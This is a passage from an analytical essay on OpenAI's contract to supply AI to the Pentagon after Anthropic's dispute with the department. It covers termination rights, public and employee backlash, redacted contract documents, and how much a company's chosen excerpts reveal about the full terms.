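Tillipman points out that termination also comes too late to prevent the use that provoked it. She adds that the government might not let a supplier leave. She cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that officials would have used "government powers" to keep it until they had a replacement. OpenAI's exact rights are unclear because it hasn't said what type of contract it signed. Many such deals are reportedly "other transactions", which fall outside the standard procurement rules and give a supplier only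 the dispute procedures it negotiated.

### The argument for staying involved

OpenAI's broader reply to its critics is that the military needs good AI and that a supplier with safeguards is better than one without. Altman told staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would say, "We'll do whatever you want." The Pentagon could also manage without a cooperative supplier. Sanders and Schneier note that it already had dozens of open-weight models. Developers can do little to restrict these models once they are downloaded. If OpenAI had refused too, the Pentagon might have ended up with weaker limits on surveillance and no outside company monitoring how it used AI.

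This is a serious argument, but it could justify almost any terms slightly better than xAI's. It also leaves out that OpenAI's agreement to replace Anthropic weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, because the Pentagon could more easily do without it. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped later deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections. OpenAI's deal may therefore have protected Americans more than an xAI deal would have, but also made it harder for Anthropic to secure stronger protections.

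OpenAI told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation, and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms. A company that only wanted to take a rival's business would have had little reason to ask for that, but OpenAI gave up almost nothing by asking. In a memo to staff reported by Fortune (2026), Altman admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He said OpenAI had been trying to calm the dispute and avoid a much worse outcome.

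Some customers and employees were skeptical. EFF cites early reports that people removed the ChatGPT app at nearly four times the usual rate after the announcement. Tillipman writes that hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed the open letter supporting Anthropic's position. She attributes the 2 March amendments to the public backlash, not to any legal review. Employees, including Jeff Dean of Google, also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

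Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, publicly called the published contract language "all lawful use" followed by text that was "not really operative except as window dressing". He risked annoying his employer by contradicting it, so he probably meant what he wrote. But he was commenting on the same excerpt everyone else could read, so his job doesn't make his comment better evidence about the rest of the contract. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with Gao's reading.

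OpenAI changed its contract within three days of publishing it, while users were leaving and its own staff were criticising the wording. The change is better evidence that public pressure constrains OpenAI than of what its executives believe, because a company that cared only about its image would have done the same. The amendment still gave Americans more protection than they had before, and critics could ask for it only because OpenAI had published the original text.

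### How much of the text is public

The Pentagon's classified-network agreements of 1 May covered eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified* (2026) reported that Oracle joined the list a few hours after the rest. According to DW, the department described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use".

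The Pentagon released almost nothing else about the terms. In July Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked whether the department had offered any of the companies terms it had denied to Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's language had changed since February. Public documents did not show whether the clauses OpenAI had advertised were still in force.

The Intercept's lawsuit produced more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, many of them heavily redacted. Only OpenAI's documents covered use on classified networks, and by September the government had not handed over the other companies' equivalents. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February has a section headed "System Oversight", which might show how much of the safety stack the Pentagon agreed to, but the government blacked out the whole section. Biddle found no such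 section in the documents from Google and xAI, but those cover earlier work, so the two companies' classified agreements may have one.

Because the company chooses which excerpts to publish, a favorable excerpt is only weak evidence that the contract is strong, while an unfavorable one is much better evidence that it is weak. Howard and Versweyveld similarly presume that OpenAI shared the language that best supported its case. Suppose a contract is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a company can find a favorable excerpt 95% of the time if its contract is strong and 70% of the time if it is weak. A favorable excerpt then raises the probability that the contract is strong from 0.5 to only 0.58, while an unfavorable one lowers it to 0.14. The drop should be smaller for OpenAI, since the Pentagon may have objected to publishing some of the better clauses.

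The full text would be much more informative because it would show how the parties defined "domestic surveillance", which clause prevails when two conflict, and whether OpenAI must change its software on request. The dispute over "minimal refusal rates" shows that a reader would also need to know that the text was the signed version and that nobody had modified it since.

Even a complete contract would not show how soldiers use a model on a classified network, and the supplier may not know either. Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. He said he did not know, according to Biddle.
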